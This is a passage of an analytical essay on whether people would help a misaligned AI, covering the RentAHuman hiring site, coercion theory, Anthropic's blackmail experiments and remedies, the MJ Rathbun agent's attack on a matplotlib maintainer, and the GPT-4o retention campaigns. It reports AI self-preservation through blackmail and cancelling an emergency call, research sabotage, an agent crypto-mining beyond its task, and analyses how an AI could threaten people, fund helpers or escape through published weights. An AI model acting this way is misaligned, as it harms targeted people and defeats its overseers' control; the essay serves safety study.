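Within days of its launch in February 2026, the site claimed 70,000 workers. Gizmodo's *Rent-a-Human Site Lets AI Agents Hire an IRL Set of Opposable Thumbs* put the number of connected AI agents at about 70 and reported that only 13% of users had linked the wallet they needed to get paid. The most popular job, holding up a sign for an AI company, was a contest that paid only the best three entrants. As an example of a company using the site to advertise, the founder showed off his own employer.

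Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, tried to find work there. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, no agent contacted him even when he charged only $5 an hour, so he started applying for jobs. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. He then took a taxi to collect some flyers, which weren't ready. After two days he had earned nothing, and The Decoder adds that every job he tried was advertising for AI start-ups. Wilkins, in Futurism, quotes Rogers calling the site "an extension of the circular AI hype machine".

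In an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit, a researcher downloaded the site's unprotected data and found 500,000 profiles, of which more than 400,000 were duplicates. Two thirds of the rest were empty, leaving roughly 30,000 with any details filled in. None of the profiles had any bookings. These figures come from a summary of the investigation in Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), which Artificial Studio uses to advertise its own AI tools.

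Three people had said publicly that an AI agent named Memeothy hired them through the site. They admitted to Die Zeit that they had contacted it themselves and made their deals on the social network X. When the newspaper wrote to Memeothy, the replies took more than a week and seemed to involve a human.

Some agents may still have hired people. Semafor reported that an agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. Gizmodo found one start-up chief who said an agent had paid him to check some files. These stories could be true even if Die Zeit's figure is right, because the payments may not have gone through the site's booking system.

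RentAHuman was still running in early December 2026. Its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles but gave no count of completed jobs. It offered people who would inspect a shop, collect a package or test an app. In October, iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) described the jobs as usually short.

The founder's profile in *RentAHuman*, a page on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, lists $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of launch. That revenue doesn't prove that AI agents were hiring anyone, because Die Zeit found that some workers paid RentAHuman $10 a month for verification, hoping agents would see their profiles more often. Two thousand such workers would account for all the revenue.

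### What the postings asked for

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 job postings publicly visible on RentAHuman on 20 February 2026. Together these had room for 12,049 workers, because one posting could ask for hundreds of people. The site's home page showed the same number as its job total, so the "more than 11,000 job ads" reported in the press were probably also places for workers rather than separate postings.

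The median posting offered $25 per worker and drew 29 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar give conflicting figures for how many places were filled, but the share in their most detailed breakdown is 0.8%.

They each read all the postings separately, marked those that raised a security concern, and sorted them into six classes of abuse.

| Class of abuse | Postings | What the poster wanted |
|---|---|---|
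| Account fraud | 8 | Workers to open accounts for someone else, often in bulk |
| Identity proxy | 4 | Someone to pose as another person professionally |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Facts about places, organisations or people |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Paid follows and comments |
| Getting round login checks | 1 | Help with one-time codes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Sign-ups to financial sites through referral links |

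The largest class is also the most debatable. It includes a request for photographs of a glacier and seven postings in which an automated system had workers phone organisations, for example to confirm a public library's opening hours. Mehta and Deshkumar even marked the Pepsi delivery as a security concern. They reasonably worry that the same method could collect sensitive facts, but a call to a library harms nobody. A posting that asked workers to find and approach a named person in San Francisco is more troubling.

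The median price across the whole site was $25 per worker, which the summary presents as the median for the six kinds of abuse. The medians for the individual kinds ranged from $1 for social media manipulation to $60 an hour for posing as someone else.

Simple screening would have caught most of the abuse. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules that looked for signs such as suspicious phrases or very low pay for a large number of workers. The rules flagged 52 postings, of which only one was harmless. The other 51 outnumber the 35 postings in the six classes, a difference the paper doesn't explain. The rules would do worse on new postings, because the researchers wrote them after labelling these ones, and a careful poster could choose different words. But the site seems to have had no such screening, since requests for a hundred accounts with shared passwords stayed up until they closed.

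Of the 303 postings, 99 (32.7%) came through "programmatic" channels, meaning that software submitted them directly instead of someone filling in a form on the website. A person could have written a short script to do this, or told an AI assistant exactly what to post, so the figure doesn't establish that an AI decided to hire anyone.

There is good evidence that many of these postings were automated. One account published 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, and some postings told workers to send results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer. An ordinary script could do both without AI. But an AI that operates a web browser looks like a human visitor, so some of the other 204 postings may also have come from AI. Workers had little chance of telling whether a poster was an AI, since the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that used programmatic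 channels.

The posting that looks most like an AI pursuing its own aims offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and included the line "I need a body." It drew 31 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar think the technical detail and quick posting suggest that an AI wrote it, but a person may have told the AI to, perhaps as a joke. They say they directly observed malicious humans using the site, but have only suggestive evidence of AI agents acting beyond their instructions.

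### Who is guilty if the workers didn't know?

When an innocent agent carries out a crime, the law normally blames whoever arranged it. Krook cites the old English case of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder.

When an AI arranges a crime, there may be nobody to convict. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to register the company and organise its meetings. The user didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and the law doesn't treat an AI as capable of having a guilty mind. A court could convict the workers of helping only with evidence that they knew the essential facts or were wilfully ignorant of them.

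Krook considers five scenarios and asks whether the user, the AI, the developer and the worker would be liable in each. Of the 20 answers, one is a clear yes, for a user who orders a crime. Ten depend on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and nine are no. Five of those nine are about the AI itself, which Krook thinks would be impractical to punish, so the gap in human responsibility is smaller than his count suggests.

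Workers could also get too much of the blame. If the user hides his identity, the worker may be the only person the police can find, and Krook expects the police to have a strong incentive to hold someone responsible. He thinks courts may come to expect workers to take reasonable care with AI clients, such as by making checks before accepting a huge transfer of money. He also proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, for users and workers where the risks are common knowledge.

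These rules would make people more careful about suspicious jobs. They would do little to stop a project split into harmless-looking jobs, because a worker who made reasonable checks would find nothing wrong. Strict liability would also be harsh on workers whose job website wrongly identifies their client as human.

### How far would money go?

A thousand errands at $25 each would cost $25,000, a sum small enough that a misaligned AI might take it from a budget its users had given it for something else. Krook points out that an agent needs a user's card or login details to hire people on ordinary job platforms, but it might also earn or steal money. He cites an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that broke into a server during training and mined cryptocurrency, which its task didn't require. Payment and identity checks could make such money harder to spend. Large projects would be harder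 to pay for, since somebody would probably notice if an AI spent enough to build a data centre.

Nobody seems to have measured how many workers refuse strange jobs or report them. Mehta and Deshkumar couldn't see private messages between posters and workers. One of the account-fraud postings drew 87 applications from 841 views, a rate at least as high as the site's average, so the job didn't obviously put people off. But applying is free, and some applicants may not have recognised the fraud. There is also no record of how many people closed the page in disgust.

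Fraudsters who have no connection to AI do find workers this way. *Homeoffice-Job macht das Privatkonto zur Durchlaufstation* (Wannenmacher, 2026) reports a warning from BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, about sham home-office jobs in which applicants pass other people's money through their own bank accounts. The fraudsters would presumably stop advertising if nobody accepted. But hiring strangers is risky for anyone with a secret, because each worker might talk. Rogers, for example, hesitated over a strange delivery and then described it in a national magazine.

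None of this is evidence that people would knowingly do grave harm for an AI's money. We can't infer what someone would do for a million dollars from their willingness to phone a library for a few. Some people do kill for money, but they are rare, and an AI that advertised for them would probably also attract the police. Higher pay might not help much, because many couriers offered $50,000 to move a box would wonder what was in it.

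An AI might not need anyone to knowingly do grave harm if it could reach its goal by paying people for ordinary jobs, such as renting a warehouse, signing for deliveries and plugging in machines. But once the authorities work out what the warehouse is for, the AI needs people who will defend it, and a courier paid $25 has good reason to leave.

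## Can an AI force people to cooperate?

A courier who can walk away is of little use to a dangerous AI once the police arrive, and many people would refuse to help it at any price. The AI could try threatening them instead, but how frightening the threat is would be only one factor in whether they obeyed.

### What makes a threat work

*Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) traces modern research on coercion to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. In its first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling argues that anyone who makes a threat needs to know what the victim treasures and fears. The victim has to understand which behaviour will bring the harm and which will prevent it, and has to believe that obeying will spare them.

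People easily overlook that a threat also depends on the victim believing that obeying will make the harm less likely. Suppose an AI tells an engineer that it will publish her secret unless she gives it access to a server. Exposure would be as bad for her as losing £100,000, and giving access would be as bad as losing £30,000, because she might lose her job. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the AI will publish if she refuses, and a 20% chance that it will publish even if she obeys. Her expected loss is equivalent to £80,000 if she refuses and £50,000 if she obeys, so she obeys. But if she trusts the AI's promise less and raises the second chance to 60%, her expected loss from obeying rises to £90,000, and she does better to refuse, even though the threatened harm is the same.

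An AI would struggle to make this promise believable. It can easily copy a secret, and the engineer can't check that it has deleted every copy. An AI that planned to threaten many people would have some reason to keep its word, because victims who heard that it had cheated would stop obeying. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists such signals to others among the things that can affect how people behave under threat. But reputation only helps if victims learn about one another, which an AI working in secret would want to prevent.

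The engineer might also doubt that the AI would carry out its threat. If it published her secret, it would lose its leverage over her and might prompt an investigation. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, argues that most threats have this weakness, because carrying them out would harm the threatener or be irrational. He lists four ways around it. Threateners can commit themselves irrevocably, stake something they would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or seem irrational. The first may work better for software, since people expect a program to do what someone has set it to do.

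It also matters whether the AI wants a person to do something or to refrain from doing it. In the book's next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling distinguishes deterrence from what he calls compellence. An AI that warns an engineer not to switch it off is trying to deter her, and she can comply by doing nothing. An AI that orders her to copy it to another computer is trying to compel her. An AI that needs helpers mostly needs compellence, which is usually harder because the person has to act, and can stall, do the job badly or claim that it is impossible.

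### One person or a whole state

To blackmail one person, an AI needs to find a secret, understand why it matters and write a message. Many AI agents can already read their users' email. Carrying out the threat may be legal, even though the law forbids making it. Robinson, Cahill and Bartels, in *Competing Theories of Blackmail*, call blackmail a "wonderfully curious offense" for this reason.

An AI that blackmails someone gets only what that person can give, and important systems often require a second person's approval. The victim can also end the threat by revealing the secret. In 2009, a television producer demanded $2 million from the talk-show host David Letterman to keep quiet about his affairs with colleagues. Letterman went to the prosecutors and told his audience about the affairs. He kept his job, and the producer went to jail.

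Threatening a state takes far more ability. The AI has to be able to do damage that the government can't prevent, for instance by attacking the power grid or using weapons. It also has to prove that it can do this damage, which may help the government defend itself. If the AI briefly shuts down part of a power grid, engineers will start looking for the flaw it used. Finally, the AI has to survive the government's response, so it needs computers that the government can't switch off or destroy, such as those in Karnofsky's AI headquarters.

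It is also more doubtful that an AI would carry out a threat against a state. An AI that runs on a country's electricity and needs its factories for new chips would hurt itself by destroying them. The threat would become more believable once the AI had its own supplies, but by then it would need much less from people.

Even a believable threat can produce a fight instead of obedience. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions whose effect he could observe, and after 18% of those that crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

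The few threats that worked came mostly from models that had already followed through on earlier ones. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had the stronger nuclear arsenal but lost every time to the other models, which had learned that it wouldn't use its weapons. Gemini 3 Flash often tried to seem unpredictable, one of Ellsberg's techniques, and had the worst record of the three.

Real governments might give in more easily. Payne cites earlier research in which AI models were much more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between America and China. A model in a game also has no citizens to protect. His results are therefore better evidence of how an AI might make threats than of how people would respond to them.

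### The blackmail experiments

In 2025 Anthropic published the best-known tests of whether AI models would blackmail someone. In these tests, which Willison describes in *Agentic Misalignment*, a model managed the email of a fictional company. From the messages it learned that an executive named Kyle was about to replace it with a model that had different goals, and that he was having an affair. In some versions its instructions gave it a goal, such as serving American interests. The model could threaten to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the replacement.

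Anthropic tested 16 models in simulated scenarios. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 each, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. In a more extreme scenario, a fault locked an executive in a dangerously hot server room, and the model could cancel the call to the emergency services. Seven of ten models canceled it more than half the time.

These rates don't measure how often AI models blackmail people in ordinary use, because Anthropic deliberately left the models no other way to reach their goals. It found that models generally preferred ethical methods when they had them, and at the time it knew of no similar case outside a test. The emails also put the affair and the shutdown side by side. Anthropic itself suggested that this might create a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses the secret because details introduced in a story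 seem meant to be used later.

Claude Opus 4 used blackmail far more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real than when it wrote that the situation was a test. This is evidence against the idea that the models were only playing along. It isn't conclusive, because the comparison relies on the model's own classification of each run, and whatever led it to believe the scenario was real may also have made it more willing to use blackmail.

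The experiments don't show whether blackmail would work, because Kyle was fictional. A real Kyle would have had good reason to refuse, since giving in would leave a blackmailer in charge of the company's email. He might also have escaped the threat by wiping the model at once, because the model had to survive to carry it out.

### Why the models did it, and what changed

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (May 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had behaved this way. They considered whether training had accidentally encouraged the behavior, but concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. Almost all of that training had consisted of conversations in which Claude had no tools. When Claude was put in charge of an inbox, it fell back on expectations from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous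 collection of text. That text includes many science fiction stories in which an AI turns on people, and the test resembles the beginning of such a story.

Several results support this explanation. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it had stepped out of the character that safety training had taught it. Misbehaviour fell when researchers trained a model on fictional stories about decent AIs, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. It kept falling during further training by trial and reward on harmlessness tasks, which makes it less likely that this kind of training caused the misbehaviour.

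The table compares some of the remedies. The training data is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | What the rate measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million tokens of examples in which an AI resists a similar temptation | Average of three tests | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | Average of three tests | 22% | About 3% |
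| About 85 million tokens of those examples | Average of three tests | 22% | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of good advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | Average of three tests | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about Claude's intended character, and stories about AIs that behave well | Blackmail only | 65% | 19% |

The three tests covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Examples of good behaviour helped only a little unless they included good reasons for it. The advice data worked especially well for its size, even though the user is the one facing the temptation in those examples. Most of its benefit came from having Claude rewrite the answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

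Kutasov and colleagues warn against training a model on scenarios that resemble the test, because this can lower the score without making the model much safer elsewhere. The test then becomes less useful for finding problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people in tests after such training, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% without such training. Opus 4.5 might still do harm in situations that nobody has tested. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating.

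A separate experiment supports the idea that text about AI affects how models behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch, varying only the text about AI, and gave them dilemmas with two possible answers. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned answer 45% of the time. The rate was 31% with most discussion of AI removed, 51% with added documents about misbehaving AIs, and 9% with added documents about well-behaved AIs.

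Many of these documents described situations like those in the questions. On questions without matching documents, the good examples still cut misaligned answers from 40% to 6%, but the bad examples made no difference. Frightening stories about AI may therefore do less harm than people fear, and a lack of good examples may matter more. Choosing a quiz answer is also much easier than giving up a chance to avoid shutdown.

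Other experiments suggest that such lessons may not last. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter for a fictional shipping business. When the charter conflicted with profit, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, but this fell to 13% when just 2% of its later training examples favoured profit. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values wouldn't have revealed the change.

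The method may also work less well for other developers. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a constitution to gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model then took harmful actions as often as before, or somewhat more often, in the test developed from the blackmail study. Adding reasons to the rules made little difference, but the reason given was that good behaviour serves American interests, which is quite different from the ethical reasoning that worked for Claude.

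Lynch and colleagues tested models from six developers in summer 2026 but give no new blackmail rates, so it is hard to know how today's models from other companies would do in the original test. They found that Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a simulated research project it had objected to in 11 of 20 runs, though its outputs in 12 of the 20 expressed suspicion that it was being tested.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested threats more directly by telling AI models to pressure other AI models. In tests where one model needed another's approval, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run when told to coerce. Claude Opus 4.6 made threats in only 17 of 2,221 runs across all the tests. These results are evidence of what models will do on request, but the models might never threaten anyone unprompted.

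The threats didn't work very well. Telling a model to use coercion raised approvals by 5.7 percentage points, compared with 18.9 points for persuasion and 31.2 for deception. A model that approved a request after a threat never gave the threat as its reason. In scheduling negotiations, coercion often secured the meeting time the model was negotiating for, but up to 45% of the negotiations ended with no meeting. A human reviewer with a family and a career would have more to fear than an AI reviewer, so threats might work better on people.

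### The MJ Rathbun incident

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked a real person who had rejected its code. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026), an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the code because the project accepts contributions only from people. The agent then researched him and published a post accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping".

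Some people doubted that an AI had done this by itself. 404 Media, in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, warned about hype around AI agents and pointed out that humans had posed as AIs on Moltbook, a social network for agents. But the agent's public activity is some evidence that it was working alone. In a post that the AI Incident Database reprints, Shambaugh found that it published the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch in which it worked regularly through the day and night. This suggests that software was running the account, but a person could still have had the idea for the attack.

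The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In a statement reprinted by the AI Incident Database, the operator called the project a kind of social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Most of the operator's messages to the agent were five to ten words long. A personality file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down, but none to attack anyone. The agent may have written some of that file.

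Nobody has been able to verify the operator's story, and there is no full record of what the operator told the agent. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

The pressure didn't get the code accepted. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the maintainers later decided the improvement wasn't worth making anyway. But about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The agent apologised, and its account became inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down.

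Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He knew how such agents worked, had already removed his personal information from data brokers, and had hours free that day to write a reply. A maintainer who thought the author was an obsessive human might have been frightened enough to accept the code.

Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into changing his decision. The attempt was poor by Schelling's standards, because the agent did the harm first and gave Shambaugh little reason to think that accepting the code would undo it. The post might have more effect on other maintainers, who now know what could happen if they reject an agent's work.

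### How useful would threats be in a takeover?

Threats can work on people an AI can't persuade or bribe. An engineer who distrusts AI, doesn't need money and believes none of the AI's arguments may still have a child or a secret to protect. If she is one of the few people who could stop a shutdown, the AI might have no other way to get her help.

An AI that coerced someone into helping would be relying on a person who wants it to fail. She would have good reason to do the job badly, keep evidence and look for a way out. The AI would have to watch her, and each new demand would give her another reason to doubt that obeying will ever end the threat. Coercion is therefore better suited to a single quick act than to months of work.

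A threat also reveals more than payment or deception does, because the victim learns that someone hostile wants something, and what it is. An AI could pretend to be a human criminal, but investigators might still trace the threat back to it. Discovery would be especially damaging for an AI like Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, whose power depends on officials trusting it. One official with proof of blackmail could persuade the rest to switch it off.

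Victims don't always ask for help. The shame that makes a secret useful to a blackmailer also makes it hard to go to the police. Letterman had advantages that a junior engineer lacks, including money, lawyers and a loyal audience. An employer could make it easier for her to come forward by promising to protect staff who report threats.

An AI that already had great power would have less to lose by being exposed. If people couldn't shut it down, it could threaten them openly, as the computer does in *Colossus*. It would still have to find out who was disobeying and punish them. Human dictators leave this to police and soldiers, many of whom serve willingly. An AI would need robots, or people who supported it for some reason other than fear.

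## Would people help an AI out of affection or because they think it is conscious?

An AI that controlled its helpers through fear would have to watch them constantly. It would do much better with people who wanted to protect it, either because they were fond of it or because they thought that it was conscious and that switching it off would be wrong.

Someone can feel affection for an AI without believing it is conscious, and vice versa. Affection makes people loyal to a particular AI, while a belief in sentience, the capacity to feel things such as pleasure and pain, gives them a moral reason to protect any AI that has it. Suppose a company plans to delete an old model. A widower who has talked to it every evening for a year would miss it badly. An engineer at the company has hardly used it, but she suspects that it can suffer and that deleting it would be like killing someone. Both might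 sign a petition to save it. The widower might also beg for a copy to run at home, and the engineer might campaign for a law against deleting models or, in an extreme case, smuggle the model out.

Different things would satisfy the engineer and the widower. If the company put the model in storage, she might stop worrying, but he would still have lost his companion. If the company gave him a new model that talked the same way, he might be content, but she would still object to deleting the old one.

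People can care about a machine without thinking that it feels anything. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) gives the example of people who are upset by videos of someone hitting a robot. People who believe an AI is sentient also don't always want it to be free. Someone who thinks AIs suffer might want companies to stop making them, which would make a takeover less likely.

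### Could such a helper be reasonable?

The engineer may be acting well by her own standards. Hardly anyone would demolish a building if there was a 10% chance that somebody was asleep inside. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the model can suffer, she may feel the same way about deleting it. But she also has to consider the chance that the model would do great harm if she set it free. If testers had told her that it lied to them and tried to escape, helping it would make her complicit, even if her motive was decent.

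Comșa argues in *AI and Consciousness* (2026) that nobody can currently find out whether an AI is conscious, because there is no agreed theory of consciousness even for humans. Most experts doubt that today's systems are conscious but are less sure about future ones. Someone can therefore think it possible that a chatbot is conscious without going beyond the evidence, but certainty does go beyond it, as *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out.

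Philosophers disagree about how to treat AI systems while it is uncertain whether they are conscious. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) recommends treating them as non-conscious until there is compelling evidence that they are conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) warns that people might mistakenly divert resources and rights from humans to machines that feel nothing. By contrast, *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that a hypothetical AI called Antony deserves moral consideration, because he may well be conscious and might matter morally even if he isn't.

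Asking an AI whether it is conscious doesn't tell us much. Models learn to talk from text by people, who often describe their feelings, and companies then train the models in how to answer questions about consciousness. When Comșa asked Gemini 3 Flash whether it was conscious, the model flatly denied it, but she thinks this answer very probably came from training. A misaligned AI could easily plead for its life, and someone who believes an AI is conscious could dismiss an honest denial as something the company made it say.

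### How many people think AI is conscious?

Colombatto and Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 Americans for *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*. According to a University of Waterloo summary, two thirds thought ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness, and people who used it more were more likely to think so. *Afraid AI will overpower humanity?*, a Salon essay calling for the liberation of AIs, reports that 67% of people in a survey of the same size believe AI is conscious.

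The two-thirds figure overstates how many people think ChatGPT is conscious, because it includes everyone who chose 2 or more on a 100-point scale, where 1 meant that ChatGPT was clearly not conscious and 100 that it clearly was. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults the same question in July and August 2024. 43% chose 1, compared with 33% in the earlier survey. The median rating was 6, so most people attributed little or no consciousness to ChatGPT.

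The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has asked Americans more directly whether any existing robots or AIs are sentient. In its 2021 and 2023 surveys, which had 3,500 participants in all, 18.8% said yes (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024, *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*). In its survey of another 1,099 adults in November and December 2024, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% weren't sure (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*).

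Neither series of surveys shows belief in conscious AI growing, although Comșa describes the public as increasingly open to the idea. Both series ended before the protests of August 2025, and AI models have improved a lot since, so belief may be more common now.

A belief in AI sentience could also work against an AI seeking power. In the 2024 survey, 66% of people supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58% in 2021. But Anthis and colleagues found that 37.7% supported legal rights for sentient AIs and 35.6% would consider demonstrating on their behalf. These results are for AIs assumed to be sentient. People are less open to AI sentience when they consider a concrete case, and far fewer people demonstrate than say they would consider it.

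People who think an AI is conscious don't seem more inclined to follow its advice. Colombatto and colleagues had participants compare the populations of countries and let them change their answers after seeing advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. Participants who thought ChatGPT was more conscious followed the advice slightly less often, if anything, while those who thought it was more intelligent followed it more often. A geography quiz is a poor test of loyalty, but the result is a reminder that wanting to protect an AI is different from wanting to obey it.

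### The campaigns to save GPT-4o

Some of the best evidence of what people will do for an AI comes from the campaigns to save GPT-4o. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default for 451 days. OpenAI removed it in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?*, the company brought the model back less than 24 hours later.

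In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for practical purposes such as work. A student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning. Lai warns that the posts came from only 381 accounts and that people may exaggerate their feelings in public.

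On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models now offered more of the warmth users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. A petition against the retirement had drawn 21,900 signatures by the time GovTech reported on it, but OpenAI retired the model on 13 February as planned.

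Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, 31% mentioned the way it talked or the quality of its answers, and 29% appealed to users' rights. Many people were therefore complaining partly as customers. Wu didn't count how many thought GPT-4o was conscious, so the figures are better evidence about attachment than about belief in sentience.

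The campaign to save GPT-4o continued after the model's retirement. The petition *Save GPT-4o* (2026) calls on OpenAI to make it open-source. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that a supporter proposed in October 2026 that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. At the time, OpenAI was about to withdraw the oldest version it still offered to software developers. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that developers will also lose access to GPT-4o in January 2027.

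Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run it, so nobody could recall GPT-4o if OpenAI met demands to publish its weights. The danger would probably be small, because GPT-4o is far behind current models. But if people made the same demand on behalf of a capable misaligned model, they would be asking the company to let it escape.

GPT-4o doesn't seem to have planned any of this. People defended it because it was pleasant to talk to, as OpenAI had trained it to be. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who regards this as a safety problem in itself, because users may oppose the retirement of a model that is very good at responding to emotions. OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and Wu quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff who wrote, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon."

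OpenAI gave way in 2025 but held firm in 2026, when it had a better replacement and much less business to lose. A company that wanted to withdraw a dangerous model while it was still popular would be closer to OpenAI's position in August 2025. The danger would give it a stronger reason to hold firm, but if the evidence were as uncertain as it is in *AI 2027*, millions of angry customers could be enough to make it give way.

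### From petitions to serious harm

An insider could do much more for an AI than a customer could. The best-known insider to try to help one is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who decided in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He invited a lawyer to represent it and published conversations with it. Google suspended him for breaching confidentiality and later dismissed him. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* notes that Google and the scientific community rejected his claim.

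Lemoine risked his career for LaMDA because he thought it was a person. However, he spoke up for it openly, and there is no sign that he tried to copy it or set it free. LaMDA was much less capable than today's models. Employees might find a current model's arguments on its own behalf more convincing, and many more of them might encounter those arguments.

Some users seem to have helped AI personas spread. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes people who came to believe they had awakened a conscious being in a chatbot, most often GPT-4o. They posted manifestos for AI rights online, along with prompts that other people could use to bring out a similar persona. Lopez calls these personas parasitic because they seem to use people to reproduce.

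Her account is weak evidence of how common this is, because she found her cases by reading public posts, which leave out everyone who kept quiet or lost interest. Some of the users may have been playing a game. It is also unclear how much of the behaviour came from the chatbot and how much from users who already wanted to believe. Still, a persona could spread this way without any plan, because the personas that inspire people to post about them are the ones others encounter.

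A machine's pleas can affect people even in a laboratory. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann et al., 2018) describes an experiment in which volunteers worked with a small humanoid robot and were then told they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them not to. Thirteen left it on, and the other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people who had heard no plea. However, the volunteers lost nothing by leaving the robot on, and nobody had told them it was dangerous. The experiment is evidence that a plea can make people hesitate, which might matter if an engineer had only seconds to act.

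A few reports describe violence connected with love for an AI. In *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025), Kashmir Hill of The New York Times describes a Florida man with serious mental illness who fell in love with a persona in ChatGPT. He came to believe that OpenAI had killed her and talked of taking revenge on its executives. He hit his father, and when the police came, he ran at them with a knife and they shot him dead.

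In a lawsuit filed against Google in March 2026, the father of another Florida man alleges that the company's Gemini chatbot posed as his son's conscious wife. He says it sent his son, armed with knives, to intercept a truck that was supposedly carrying a humanoid robot. No truck came, and the son later killed himself. Google has replied that Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times, and no court has established what happened.

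These men were apparently willing to hurt people for an AI, but neither AI seems to have had a real plan. People in such distress would also make poor accomplices, because their families and the police are likely to notice. There seems to be no documented case of someone seriously harming others to help an AI pursue a goal of its own. Until recently hardly any AIs could do so, so the lack of cases is only mildly reassuring.

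### Should companies protect their models' welfare?

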